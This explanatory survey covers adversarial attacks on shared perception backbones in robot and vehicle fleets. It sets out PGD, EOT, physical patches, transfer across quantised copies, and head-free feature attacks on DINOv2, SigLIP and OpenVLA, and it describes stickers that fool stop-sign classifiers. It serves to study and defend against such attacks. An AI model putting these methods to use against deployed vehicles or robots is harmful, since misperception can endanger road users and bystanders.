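# How one adversarial attack can affect a whole fleet through a shared perception backbone

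## Adversarial examples, perception backbones and what a fleet shares

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labeled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Robots and automated vehicles depend on neural networks of this kind to turn camera images into something they can act on, such as the position of a pedestrian or the next movement of a gripper.

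Machines in one fleet usually run the same network, and machines from different makers often use the same publicly released perception backbone. An attacker who finds an input that fools one machine may therefore be able to fool many others with it. The likelihood depends on what the machines share, which can range from every trained weight to little more than similar training data.

### How an attacker computes an adversarial example

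Training a network means adjusting its weights until a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, becomes small. An attack uses the same machinery in reverse: the weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the image until the loss becomes large. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the network, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image. The attacker then has to solve this problem:

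maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Here it caps the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), though some studies cap the overall size of the change instead. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to move up or down by up to eight steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attack methods, uses 16/255 and describes it as common practice.

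Such small changes are enough because their effects add up across the whole image. To a first approximation, the loss rises by the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i and gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that value. An attacker maximises this sum by shifting every value by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss, for a total rise of ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the total can be large even when ε is small. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less because most of its effects cancel out.

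Making this move once is the fast gradient sign method. The approximation only holds close to the starting image, however, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and it works as follows:

1. Start from the image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
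3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε, and keep all pixel values in the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255, which is just enough to reach the edge of their budget.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) examined how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended at clearly different altered images with very similar losses, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from small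 images (handwritten digits and tiny photographs) and does not exclude a rare, much higher peak. It does suggest that an attacker can choose among many adversarial examples that work about equally well for one picture.

Only step 2 requires the network's weights, so it matters a great deal who else has a copy of them.

The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong output in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead. For example, an untargeted attack succeeds if a car's network mistakes a stop sign for anything else, while a targeted attack might require the network to output a particular speed limit. Targeted attacks are harder, and Wang and colleagues allow them 300 steps, compared with ten for untargeted attacks. They are also scored more strictly, and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic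 Attack* (2026) counts an attack as a failure if it changes the label to something other than the intended one. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable.

### Universal perturbations and patches

PGD in this form starts afresh with every image, which makes it awkward to use against a moving machine whose camera delivers many images a second. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the same change works on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it as a change v, within a size limit, that alters the network's label for at least a chosen share of natural images. Their algorithm goes through sample images one by one. Whenever v does not fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims v back to the size limit.

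They computed such a perturbation for each of six image classifiers, using 10,000 sample images and a maximum change of 10 on the 255-step scale. On 50,000 other images, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. (This figure counts every changed label, whether or not the original label was correct.)

A universal perturbation still covers the whole image, so the attacker has to get at the camera's data or put something over its lens. An adversarial patch, a visible printed or displayed pattern that causes errors when it is in view, needs neither. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small and replaced part of the image, optimising one pattern over many scenes, positions and sizes. A classifier labelled their photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a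 printed sticker of the pattern on the table, it changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The classifier was one of five they had used to compute the pattern, so this was an attack on a known model.

The budget for a patch is usually a limit on its area. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, caps the patch's visible size and leaves its colours free. The patch is the more worrying of the two for a fleet, because it can stay where somebody put it and every machine that passes will have it in view.

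### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and can run PGD on it directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between and may, for example, know the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) but not the weights.

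Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, use "grey-box" more narrowly, for an attacker who knows at least the weights of the target's backbone. Anyone who attacks a product built on a public backbone is in this position, because they can download the weights. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* likewise assumes an attacker who takes an encoder from an open platform but has no access to the tasks that others have built on it.

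An attacker without the target model's weights can still compute an attack on their own model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the target. If the attack works there, it has transferred.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the target model gets wrong, but studies differ in which inputs they count. Arakelyan and colleagues divide by all test images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) divides only by the images that the target classified correctly before the attack. If a model misclassifies 10% of unaltered images, the first method gives a success rate of 10% with no attack, while the second gives zero. Studies of robots often report the task success rate instead, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, so a strong attack produces a low number.

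### Backbones, heads and why developers reuse them

Most perception networks have two parts. The backbone, by far the larger part, turns an image into features, which are long lists of numbers that represent the image's content in a more usable form than raw pixels. A head turns the features into the output a task requires, such as a class, a box around a pedestrian or an action. If b is the backbone and h is the head, the network computes h(b(x)) for an image x. Several heads can use the same features, so a vehicle could process each camera image once and use the features to find both lane markings and pedestrians. A disturbance in b(x) then reaches all of those heads. Researchers tend to call the backbone a vision encoder when it belongs to a model that also handles language or actions.

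Developers have a strong economic reason to reuse backbones. One group pretrains a backbone on a very large collection of images and releases a checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights. Others then fine-tune it, training it further for their own task, either by adjusting all the weights or by leaving the backbone frozen and training only a head. DINOv3, a public backbone from Meta, was pretrained on 1.7 billion images. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector for AI-generated images that uses the seven-billion-parameter version, frozen, and adds a head with 8,194 parameters (two outputs, each with 4,096 weights and one constant). Training the head took about 2,000 images and less than five minutes on a single graphics card.

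Adapting a smaller backbone also takes little time and energy. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) fitted DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to photographs from wildlife cameras in the UK, and a full training run took about 44 minutes and 0.19 kWh of GPU energy. These figures exclude pretraining, which the backbone's developers had already done. Few robotics groups could repeat it, and most have no reason to try.

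Open robot policies, the published networks that control robots, show the same pattern. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the model joins the features of two public encoders, DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP. A small projector converts these features into a form that a language model can process together with the instruction, and an action head produces the command, such as seven numbers that move an arm. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) uses DINOv3 in a controller that generates movements by removing noise step by step from a random sequence of actions.

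DINOv2 is part of both a wildlife classifier and a robot controller, which may come from unrelated developers. They do not necessarily use the same weights. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* compares four DINOv2 models and five DINOv3 models of different sizes, and fine-tuning can change the released weights of any of them.

### Degrees of sharing

Two machines can thus have more or less of a perception network in common. The table runs from the closest relation to the loosest.

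| What two machines share | What differs between their networks | What an attacker with one network has of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Nothing | The exact gradient |
| The same frozen backbone, with different heads | The head | The exact features, without the head |
| The same checkpoint, fully fine-tuned for each | Potentially all weights, by an amount that depends on the fine-tuning | An approximation of the backbone |
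| The same architecture, trained afresh | All weights | The layout of the layers |
| Overlapping training data, with different architectures | Layout and weights | A model that learned a similar task from similar images |

An attack does not need to transfer, in the strict sense, between vehicles with identical weights, because the surrogate and the target are the same model. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of deepfakes (faked or manipulated images of people) and tried attacks from each on all 60, which gave 3,600 ordered pairs. They classed the 60 pairs in which an attack was tested on the detector used to compute it as white-box, and only the other 3,540 measured transfer. Any two vehicles running the same software version correspond to one of the 60 white-box pairs. Somebody who extracts the network from a single purchased unit has the exact gradient for every vehicle on that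 version, and an adversarial example that works on one copy works on every other copy that receives the same input. A fleet halfway through an update contains two versions, which may be related only as two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are.

Whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned also matters a good deal to an attacker. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), a study of attacks on video models, treats the two as separate cases. If the backbone is frozen, the attacker can compute the product's b(x) exactly from the public checkpoint. Full fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights and therefore its gradient, so the best direction of attack on the public checkpoint is no longer quite the best one on the product. An outsider often can't easily tell which case applies. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy*, for example, trains its encoders in three ways (frozen, fine-tuned and from random weights),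 and a short product description could easily omit which one a robot's maker chose.

"Shared backbone" has two meanings in the research literature. Arakelyan and colleagues use it to mean the same released weights, while Mamede and colleagues say two detectors have an "exact backbone" in common when they have the same architecture. Mamede and colleagues combined six architectures with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, so two ResNet34 detectors count as sharing an exact backbone even if one was pretrained on everyday photographs and the other on face recognition. Lu and colleagues use "backbone" for OpenVLA's language model and call the part that processes images the vision encoder. A transfer rate between two separately pretrained ResNet34 networks therefore doesn't estimate how well an attack would transfer between two robots with the same downloaded encoder.

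## Identical copies and what one attack must survive to work on all of them

A fleet is simplest to analyse when every vehicle runs the same software version. An attack on one vehicle is then a white-box attack on all of them, because their identical weights compute the same function.

This holds exactly in theory and almost exactly on real chips. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a long sum can change its last digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts first. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes cases in which a model labels the same input differently solely because of the hardware. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that the order of addition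 can be enough to cause a misclassification without any change to the input, although the study covered linear classifiers and graph neural networks, not image backbones. Rounding differences normally matter only when two labels are nearly tied, and an attack that keeps raising the loss after the label flips should leave a much larger margin.

The bigger difference between two identical vehicles is the input. They pass the same sticker at different distances and angles and in different light. Their lenses and cameras are calibrated slightly differently, and their software may crop or compress the picture before the network receives it. The frames before and after also matter, because few machines act on a single picture.

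### Expectation over Transformation

PGD, as described so far, finds a change that works on one exact image, and small rotations or shifts in lighting often ruin it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes in viewing conditions inside the optimisation. Their method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), solves this problem:

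maximise E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)] over δ, with t drawn from T, subject to E[d(t(x + δ), t(x))] ≤ ε

Here t is one transformation the picture might undergo on its way to the network, such as a rotation by ten degrees with slightly dimmer light and some camera noise. T is the distribution of transformations the attacker expects, and E is the average over T. The attacker looks for a single δ that gives a high loss on average over many views. For a solid object, x is the surface texture and t renders the object from one viewpoint. The budget also changes, because d measures the difference between the altered and the original object after the transformation, which is what the camera would record.

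Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attacker estimates it. In each round, the attacker draws a fresh sample of transformations, computes the gradient of the loss through each one, averages the gradients and moves δ a small step in that direction. Otherwise the procedure is the same as PGD.

Athalye and colleagues used the targeted version, which maximises the average logarithm of the probability of a chosen wrong label. Because of the logarithm, the optimisation favours textures that work moderately well from every view over textures that work very well from only one side. A texture that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 in one view and 0.001 in another scores about −3.5 on average, whereas one that gives it 0.5 in both scores −0.7.

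The attacker has to guess T, the range of views the attack must survive, and the attack is not guaranteed to work on views outside it. A wider T also requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack needs a smaller perturbation to survive rotation alone than to survive rotation, shifts and rescaling together, and for a sufficiently wide T no solution exists. A uniform fleet should therefore be an easier target than a varied one running the same network, because when every vehicle has the same camera at the same height, the attacker has a narrower range of views to cover.

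### Early physical tests

In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. A public image classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of cases on average. For 200 textures on simulated solid objects, the average was 83.4%, but the rate varied widely between textures.

They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while moving around them. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. These results are impressive because the attack had to survive inaccurate printing as well as changes of viewpoint. However, the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a far smaller range than a vehicle covers as it drives up to a sign.

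Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) came closer to that situation in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their optimisation combined simulated transformations with real photographs of signs at various distances and angles, because simulation alone may miss physical effects. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, filmed it with a phone from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. One of their two sign classifiers labelled the sign as the intended speed limit in 84.8% of these frames, although it had labelled the unaltered sign correctly in every frame of the baseline test. A similar attack on the other classifier succeeded in 87.5% of frames. The attacker knew both classifiers.

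The researchers had cropped the signs out of the pictures by hand, but a vehicle's software would have to do this itself. With a partly random crop, the attack produced the intended label an average of 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. It still produced some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time. The change in cropping therefore reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label appeared much more than it reduced the overall error rate.

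These experiments showed that one object can fool one network from many viewpoints, but the networks were small or old by today's standards, so we can't infer much about a current vehicle from the percentages. Newer tests control the viewing conditions more carefully. For example, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) evaluates patches against person detectors over a range of angles, distances and image positions, with the patches displayed on a flat screen so that trials are repeatable.

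### From single frames to a decision

A success rate per frame does not translate directly into a success rate per encounter. Suppose a patch is in a vehicle's view for 20 frames and fools the network in 60% of them. If the vehicle's software accepts an object only after the network has detected it in five consecutive frames, the chance that the patch fools the vehicle need not be 60%.

A patch that makes the network detect an object that isn't there has to succeed in five frames in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of this for any given five frames would be 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, and the chance of at least one such run in the 20 frames would be about 48%. A patch that hides a real object only has to prevent the network from making five correct detections in a row, and under independence it would manage this about 90% of the time.

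The frames are not independent, though, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the network is a fixed function. If the patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. The table shows the results for other arrangements of the successes at the same 60% rate.

| How the successes fall | Patch creates a false object | Patch hides a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 48% | 90% |
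| In the first 12 frames and none of the last 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Three successes, then two failures, repeated | 0% | 100% |
| In every frame on 60% of approaches, in none on the rest | 60% | 60% |

The per-frame success rate is compatible with anything from certain failure to certain success, so assuming that frames are independent can overestimate or underestimate an attack's chances. The result also depends on how the vehicle combines frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected vehicles to take a vote over several frames. If frames were independent, the attack would succeed 68% of the time when it needed a simple majority of five frames, compared with 7.8% when it needed all five in a row.

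Their data suggest that failures cluster in practice. They photographed a stop sign with graffiti-like stickers from 15 positions, and the attack produced the intended label in ten. All five failures were among the eight positions at 5 or 10 feet from the sign, and the attack worked at all seven positions at 15 feet or more. If the failures had fallen at random, the chance of all five being among the nearest eight would have been about 2%. In the head-on photographs, the attack worked at every distance from 40 feet down to 10 and failed at 5. Images from a camera approaching head-on would probably have received a long run of wrong labels and then a correct one, perhaps too late to be of use.

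Clusters also repeat across a fleet because the next vehicle to follow the same path past the sign gets nearly the same sequence of frames and runs it through the same function.

Real systems use more complicated rules than five in a row. Many vehicles have a tracker that links detections over time and tolerates occasional mistakes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that an attack aimed only at the detector had to fool it more than 98% of the time to affect the tracker's results. An attack designed around the tracker almost always succeeded after altering three frames on average, compared with at most 25% of the time for attacks on detection alone. The type and timing of the network's errors can evidently matter more than their number.

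*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes how some commercial traffic sign recognition systems remember a sign once they have detected it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. If each of the 20 frames were such a moment and the outcomes were independent, the chance of success would be 0.6²⁰, about one in 27,000. The clustered cases in the table would still give 0% or 60%. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues for measuring the outcome of the whole driving system, such as the collision rate, and this arithmetic is a good reason to do so.

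### Full-precision and quantised copies

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers and then quantise it, storing and processing it with shorter numbers, often 8-bit integers, so that it runs faster on a small chip. If every unit runs the same quantised file, the copies are still identical apart from hardware effects. Quantisation matters if a fleet has several kinds of chip, or if the attacker has only the full-precision original, such as a public checkpoint.

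Rounding can shrink a perturbation or enlarge it. If a network rounds values to the nearest 0.1, a change from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears because both become 0.5, but a change from 0.52 to 0.56 becomes one from 0.5 to 0.6. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested how this affects attacks on three networks small enough for microcontrollers. They computed attacks on the full-precision version of each network, quantised the altered images and gave them to the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The table shows some of their accuracy results for a classifier of tiny photographs, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

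| Attack computed on the full-precision copy | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, limiting the largest change | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label, so its images end up just across the boundary between two labels, and rounding easily pushes them back. Rounding barely reduced the success of AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. An attacker who wants to fool every copy would have no reason to keep the images so close to the boundary.

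Costa and Pinto also attribute the weaker attacks' poor transfer to mismatched gradients. For two of their three networks, they measured a cosine similarity of 0 between the full-precision and quantised gradients, which would mean that the attack directions are unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with AutoAttack's success on the same networks. Costa and Pinto could obtain a gradient from the quantised networks only by converting them back to full precision, which may partly explain the measurement.

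On larger networks the loss is sometimes substantial. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) compared full-precision and 8-bit versions of three common image classifiers. Average accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, but on 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary images one version was right and the other wrong. They then ran PGD on the 8-bit version with a budget of 8/255, using only images that both versions had classified correctly. The attack fooled the 8-bit version more than 98% of the time, but on 30.2% to 50.9% of all test images the 8-bit version was wrong and the full-precision version was still right. Roughly half to two-thirds of the images therefore fooled both. Engineers who replay a suspicious image from the fleet on the full-precision model at headquarters may see nothing wrong.

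Rounding can also weaken patches, although they are not limited to small changes and so might be expected to survive it better. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) computed patches on full-precision networks and applied them digitally to quantised ones. Their abstract gives success rates above 70% even with 2-bit numbers, but this holds for only some of their tests. On everyday photographs, the success rate of one patch attack on the classifier ResNet34 fell from 98% at full precision to 52% at 2 bits. For two transformers, the newer type of network to which DINOv2 also belongs, the same attack's success rate fell from 90–94% to 62–65% at 8 bits. A patch that works on well over half of the pictures is still a serious problem.

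The most recent measurements found that attacks lost almost no effectiveness when transferred between full-precision and 8-bit versions, though on a different kind of data. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify brain signals (EEG). An 8-bit version kept an accuracy of 22.6% under a direct attack and 22.8% under an attack computed on the full-precision version. For one architecture, a simulated 8-bit network and one running on an Nvidia Jetson chip gave the same answer on 97.8% of attacked inputs. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that attacks computed on a surrogate, built by querying an 8-bit device, worked equally well on 8-bit hardware and full-precision models. But it also states that the attack becomes less effective at full precision, which seems to conflict with the first claim.

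Two vehicles with the same model file but different chips may not agree on every input. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit model file on seven classes of hardware with fixed quantisation settings and concluded that "quantize once, deploy anywhere" is unsafe for embedded and automotive use. The study did not involve attacks.

In these results, attacks that barely cross the decision boundary often fail on a copy with a different number format, but strong attacks usually still work on a large share of inputs, sometimes nearly all.

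### Cameras and image processing

An image signal processor (ISP) sits between the sensor and the network and turns raw electrical readings into a colour picture. It corrects black levels, reduces noise and adjusts colours, and manufacturers do this differently. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) measured the effect of such differences, without any attack, by running the same classifier on several phone models. Accuracy was about the same on all of them, but for most classes, around 15% of the images produced at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The disagreement was much smaller within a single phone model, which suggests that a fleet with one camera supplier should behave more uniformly than a mixed one.

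An attacker can use these differences to target particular cameras. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) presents attacks that fool one particular ISP or lens but leave other cameras feeding the same classifier unaffected. In tests on automotive ISPs and optics, more than 90% of these targeted attacks succeeded. So identical weights do not guarantee that an attack on one vehicle works on another. However, these attacks were designed to spare the other cameras, while someone attacking a whole fleet would want an attack that works on all of them.

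EOT can do that by including the camera's processing in T as another transformation. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes earlier attacks that build a simulated ISP into the optimisation, including Camera-Agnostic Patch. As with viewpoints, covering more cameras should require a larger or more visible pattern. Different cameras therefore make the attack harder, but they don't put a firm limit on what one patch can do.

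### Where copies stop being identical

Software updates are the most common reason a fleet contains different networks. Hao and colleagues point out that devices come online irregularly, so some still run old versions after an update. They also cite Facebook's estimate that its models ran on more than 2,000 types of chip, for which engineers may have to adapt one model into thousands of versions. One maker's vehicle fleet will vary far less, but it can easily contain two or three versions at a time. An attacker who has all of them can include them in the average, as Brown and colleagues did with the five classifiers they used to make their toaster patch. An attacker who has only one version needs the attack to transfer to the others.

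Adapting each machine individually would go further. If a warehouse robot kept training on its own camera images, its weights would gradually diverge from those of the other robots, and an attack computed on it would no longer be a white-box attack on the rest. How much this helps depends on which weights change and by how much. Training only the head would leave the backbone's features unchanged. None of the experiments above tested such a fleet, so the size of the effect is unknown. A maker could also deliberately give units different models.

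The remaining difference between vehicles is their sensors. A printed pattern changes the colours that a camera records but not the distance that a radar or lidar (a laser scanner) measures. The same patch can fool the image networks in two vehicles and still lead to different behaviour if one relies on its camera alone and the other compares the camera with lidar. The outcome depends on which sensor the software prioritises when they disagree.

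## How a disturbance in the backbone's features reaches the outputs built on it

Two robots may have the same frozen backbone but different heads, one for sorting parcels and the other for estimating distances. An attacker who has downloaded the backbone may have neither head. The attacker then can't run PGD against either robot's final output, but can attack the features, which both robots compute in the same way.

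### Attacking the features without a head

Arakelyan and colleagues describe a simple attack of this kind, which they call the backbone attack. It is PGD with a different loss. The attacker looks for an altered image whose features point in a different direction from those of the original, and measures this by cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With b for the backbone and x for the clean image, the attack works as follows:

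1. Run the clean image through the backbone and store its features, z = b(x). They stay fixed from here on.
2. Start from the clean image plus a random change within the budget ε.
3. Compute the features of the current image, z′ = b(x′), and the loss 1 − cos(z′, z).
4. Take one PGD step that raises this loss, which lowers the similarity, and project the result back into the budget.
5. Return to step 3, for a fixed number of rounds.

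The random start, which Arakelyan and colleagues treat as optional, is useful because the unaltered image has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself. This is the maximum, so the gradient there is zero and gives the attacker no direction to move in.

These steps require only the backbone and an image, without a label or a head. The attacker doesn't have to know what the image shows or what the robot will do with the features. But this version of the attack can't aim for a particular wrong output, and moving the features doesn't guarantee that any output will be wrong.

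Cosine similarity can be misleading if all of a backbone's feature vectors share a large component. The vectors (101, 100) and (100, 101) have a similarity of 0.99995, although they lie on exactly opposite sides of their average, (100.5, 100.5). Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) found in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that some public backbones have off-centre features like these, so their version of the attack subtracts the average features of a set of sample images before computing the similarity.

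### Which heads fail

Suppose a backbone produces only two features, and an attack moves them from (2, 1) to (−1, 1). Their cosine similarity with the original features falls from 1 to about −0.32. Three heads use these features, each for its own yes-or-no decision. Each head computes a weighted sum of the two features, using its own weights, and answers yes if the sum is positive.

| Weights of the head | Score before | Score after | Does the answer change? |
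|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | Yes |
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | No |

The attack moved the features by (−3, 0), so only the first feature changed. Moving the features by Δ changes the score of a head with weights w by w·Δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. The third head has a weight of zero on the first feature, so no change in that feature can affect its score. The attack can make a head fail only if the head's score depends on the direction in which the features moved.

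That condition is necessary but not sufficient. A head with weights (1, 3) also depends on the first feature, but its score only falls from 5 to 2, so its answer stays the same. A head fails only if the movement pushes its score towards the wrong answer by more than the score's original distance from zero.

An attacker who knows none of the heads can sensibly aim to lower the cosine similarity. If many heads of this simple kind had weights pointing in random directions, the share that changed their answer would equal the angle between the old and new features divided by 180 degrees. In the example the angle is about 108 degrees, so about 60% of the heads would change their answer. At a similarity of −1 the features have reversed, and every such head changes its answer, including the one with weights (0, 1).

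Real heads are more complicated. Their weights are learned in training, many heads add a constant to the score, and a head with several layers can be sensitive to a direction for some images and not for others. Even so, a shift in the features affects a head only if the head's output varies along that shift.

Experiments on real backbones also show that the direction of a disturbance matters. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked vision transformers. These models cut an image into small squares and represent each square by a vector called a token. Attention determines how much information each token takes from the others. One version of the attack displaced the final features and another disrupted the attention pattern in the last layer, both without using labels or a head.

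Which of the two versions did more harm depended on the task. With a budget of 2/255, displacing the features of one transformer made its classifier wrong on 97.9% of test images, while disrupting its attention made it wrong on 86.4%. Disrupting attention did more harm to tasks that depend on where things are in the image. Silva and colleagues tested two such tasks on DINOv2 with a budget of 8/255. In segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.45 to 0.044 when they displaced the features and to 0.010 when they disrupted attention. The error in estimated depth rose from 0.46 to 1.07 with displaced features and to 1.35 with disrupted attention.

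However, both versions did so much damage that a task's lower sensitivity to one of them gave it little protection. Combining the two harmed each of these tasks about as much as the more harmful version alone. Knowing the head still helped the attacker with depth, where an earlier attack computed through the head raised the error to 2.74.

### Several tasks on one backbone

Pulfer and colleagues measured how much one disturbance harms both classification and segmentation when the two tasks have separate heads on the same small, frozen DINOv2 backbone. They set the typical (root-mean-square) change to about 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale. In the table, patch tokens are the vectors for each square of the image, and the class token is an additional vector that summarises the whole image.

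| Where Pulfer and colleagues aimed the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Patch tokens of the backbone | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Class token of the backbone | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Classification head | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2% |

The attack on the patch tokens used neither head, yet it did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. On the next larger DINOv2 model, it did slightly more damage to segmentation than the attack through the segmentation head, leaving an overlap of 7.5% rather than 8.9%. The heads were not fragile in general, since the smaller model still reached 94.5% on classification and 80.3% on segmentation after ordinary blurring of the images.

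Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on a particular head have a limited effect on other tasks. Their results support this only for the attack on the segmentation head, which left 40.6% of the classifications correct. The attack on the classification head reduced the segmentation overlap to 19.8%, about as low as the attack on the class token did.

A disturbance can also pass through a much larger model that sits on top of the backbone. PaliGemma, which describes images and answers questions about them, uses SigLIP as its vision encoder. SigLIP is also one of the two encoders in OpenVLA. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder without using PaliGemma's language model. The attack lowered a standard score for PaliGemma's caption quality from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions whose answer is a number. Guessing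 gets many yes-or-no questions right, which probably explains part of the difference.

These attacks are far from practical as a sticker on a road sign. Pulfer and colleagues computed a separate change for every image and report that the attack doesn't withstand operations such as resizing and flipping. An attacker in the physical world would have to combine the feature loss with a method such as expectation over transformation (EOT).

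In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) tested a network for fisheye car cameras that has one shared encoder and four heads. The heads estimate distance, segment the scene, find moving pixels and detect objects. With full access to the network, the researchers attacked one head at a time on 100 test images and measured the effect on the others. The table shows the relative fall in three of the scores when any wrong output counted as a successful attack.

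| Head under attack | Segmentation | Motion | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −14.0% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Segmentation | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Motion | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Object detection | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |

The attack on segmentation harmed object detection almost as much as the attack on object detection did, but the reverse was not true. Attacks on other heads barely affected the motion head, which Sobh and colleagues attribute to its second input. The head compares the current frame with the previous one, and they had altered only one of the two. A patch that appears in both frames would remove this advantage. The table shows harm to other tasks only as a side effect of attacking one task, because Sobh and colleagues left attacks on several tasks at once to future work.

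*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that such a joint attack is hard because one change to the image has to fool every task at once. If an attack fools a car's object classifier but not its depth estimate, the car can still use the depth estimate to avoid an accident. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) reports a related difficulty with models derived from CLIP, a public encoder trained to match images with text. Different tasks' gradients conflict, so it is hard to find one direction of change that works for all of them, and detailed tasks such as detection and segmentation tend to dominate the optimisation.

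This difficulty applies mainly to an attacker who works through the heads and has to balance their losses, because an attack on the features has only one loss. Completely reversing the features always changes the answer of every simple linear head at once. The attacker is limited by how far a change to the image within the budget can move the features towards such a reversal. In the DINOv2 experiment, changing pixel values by a few steps each moved the features far enough to ruin both tasks.

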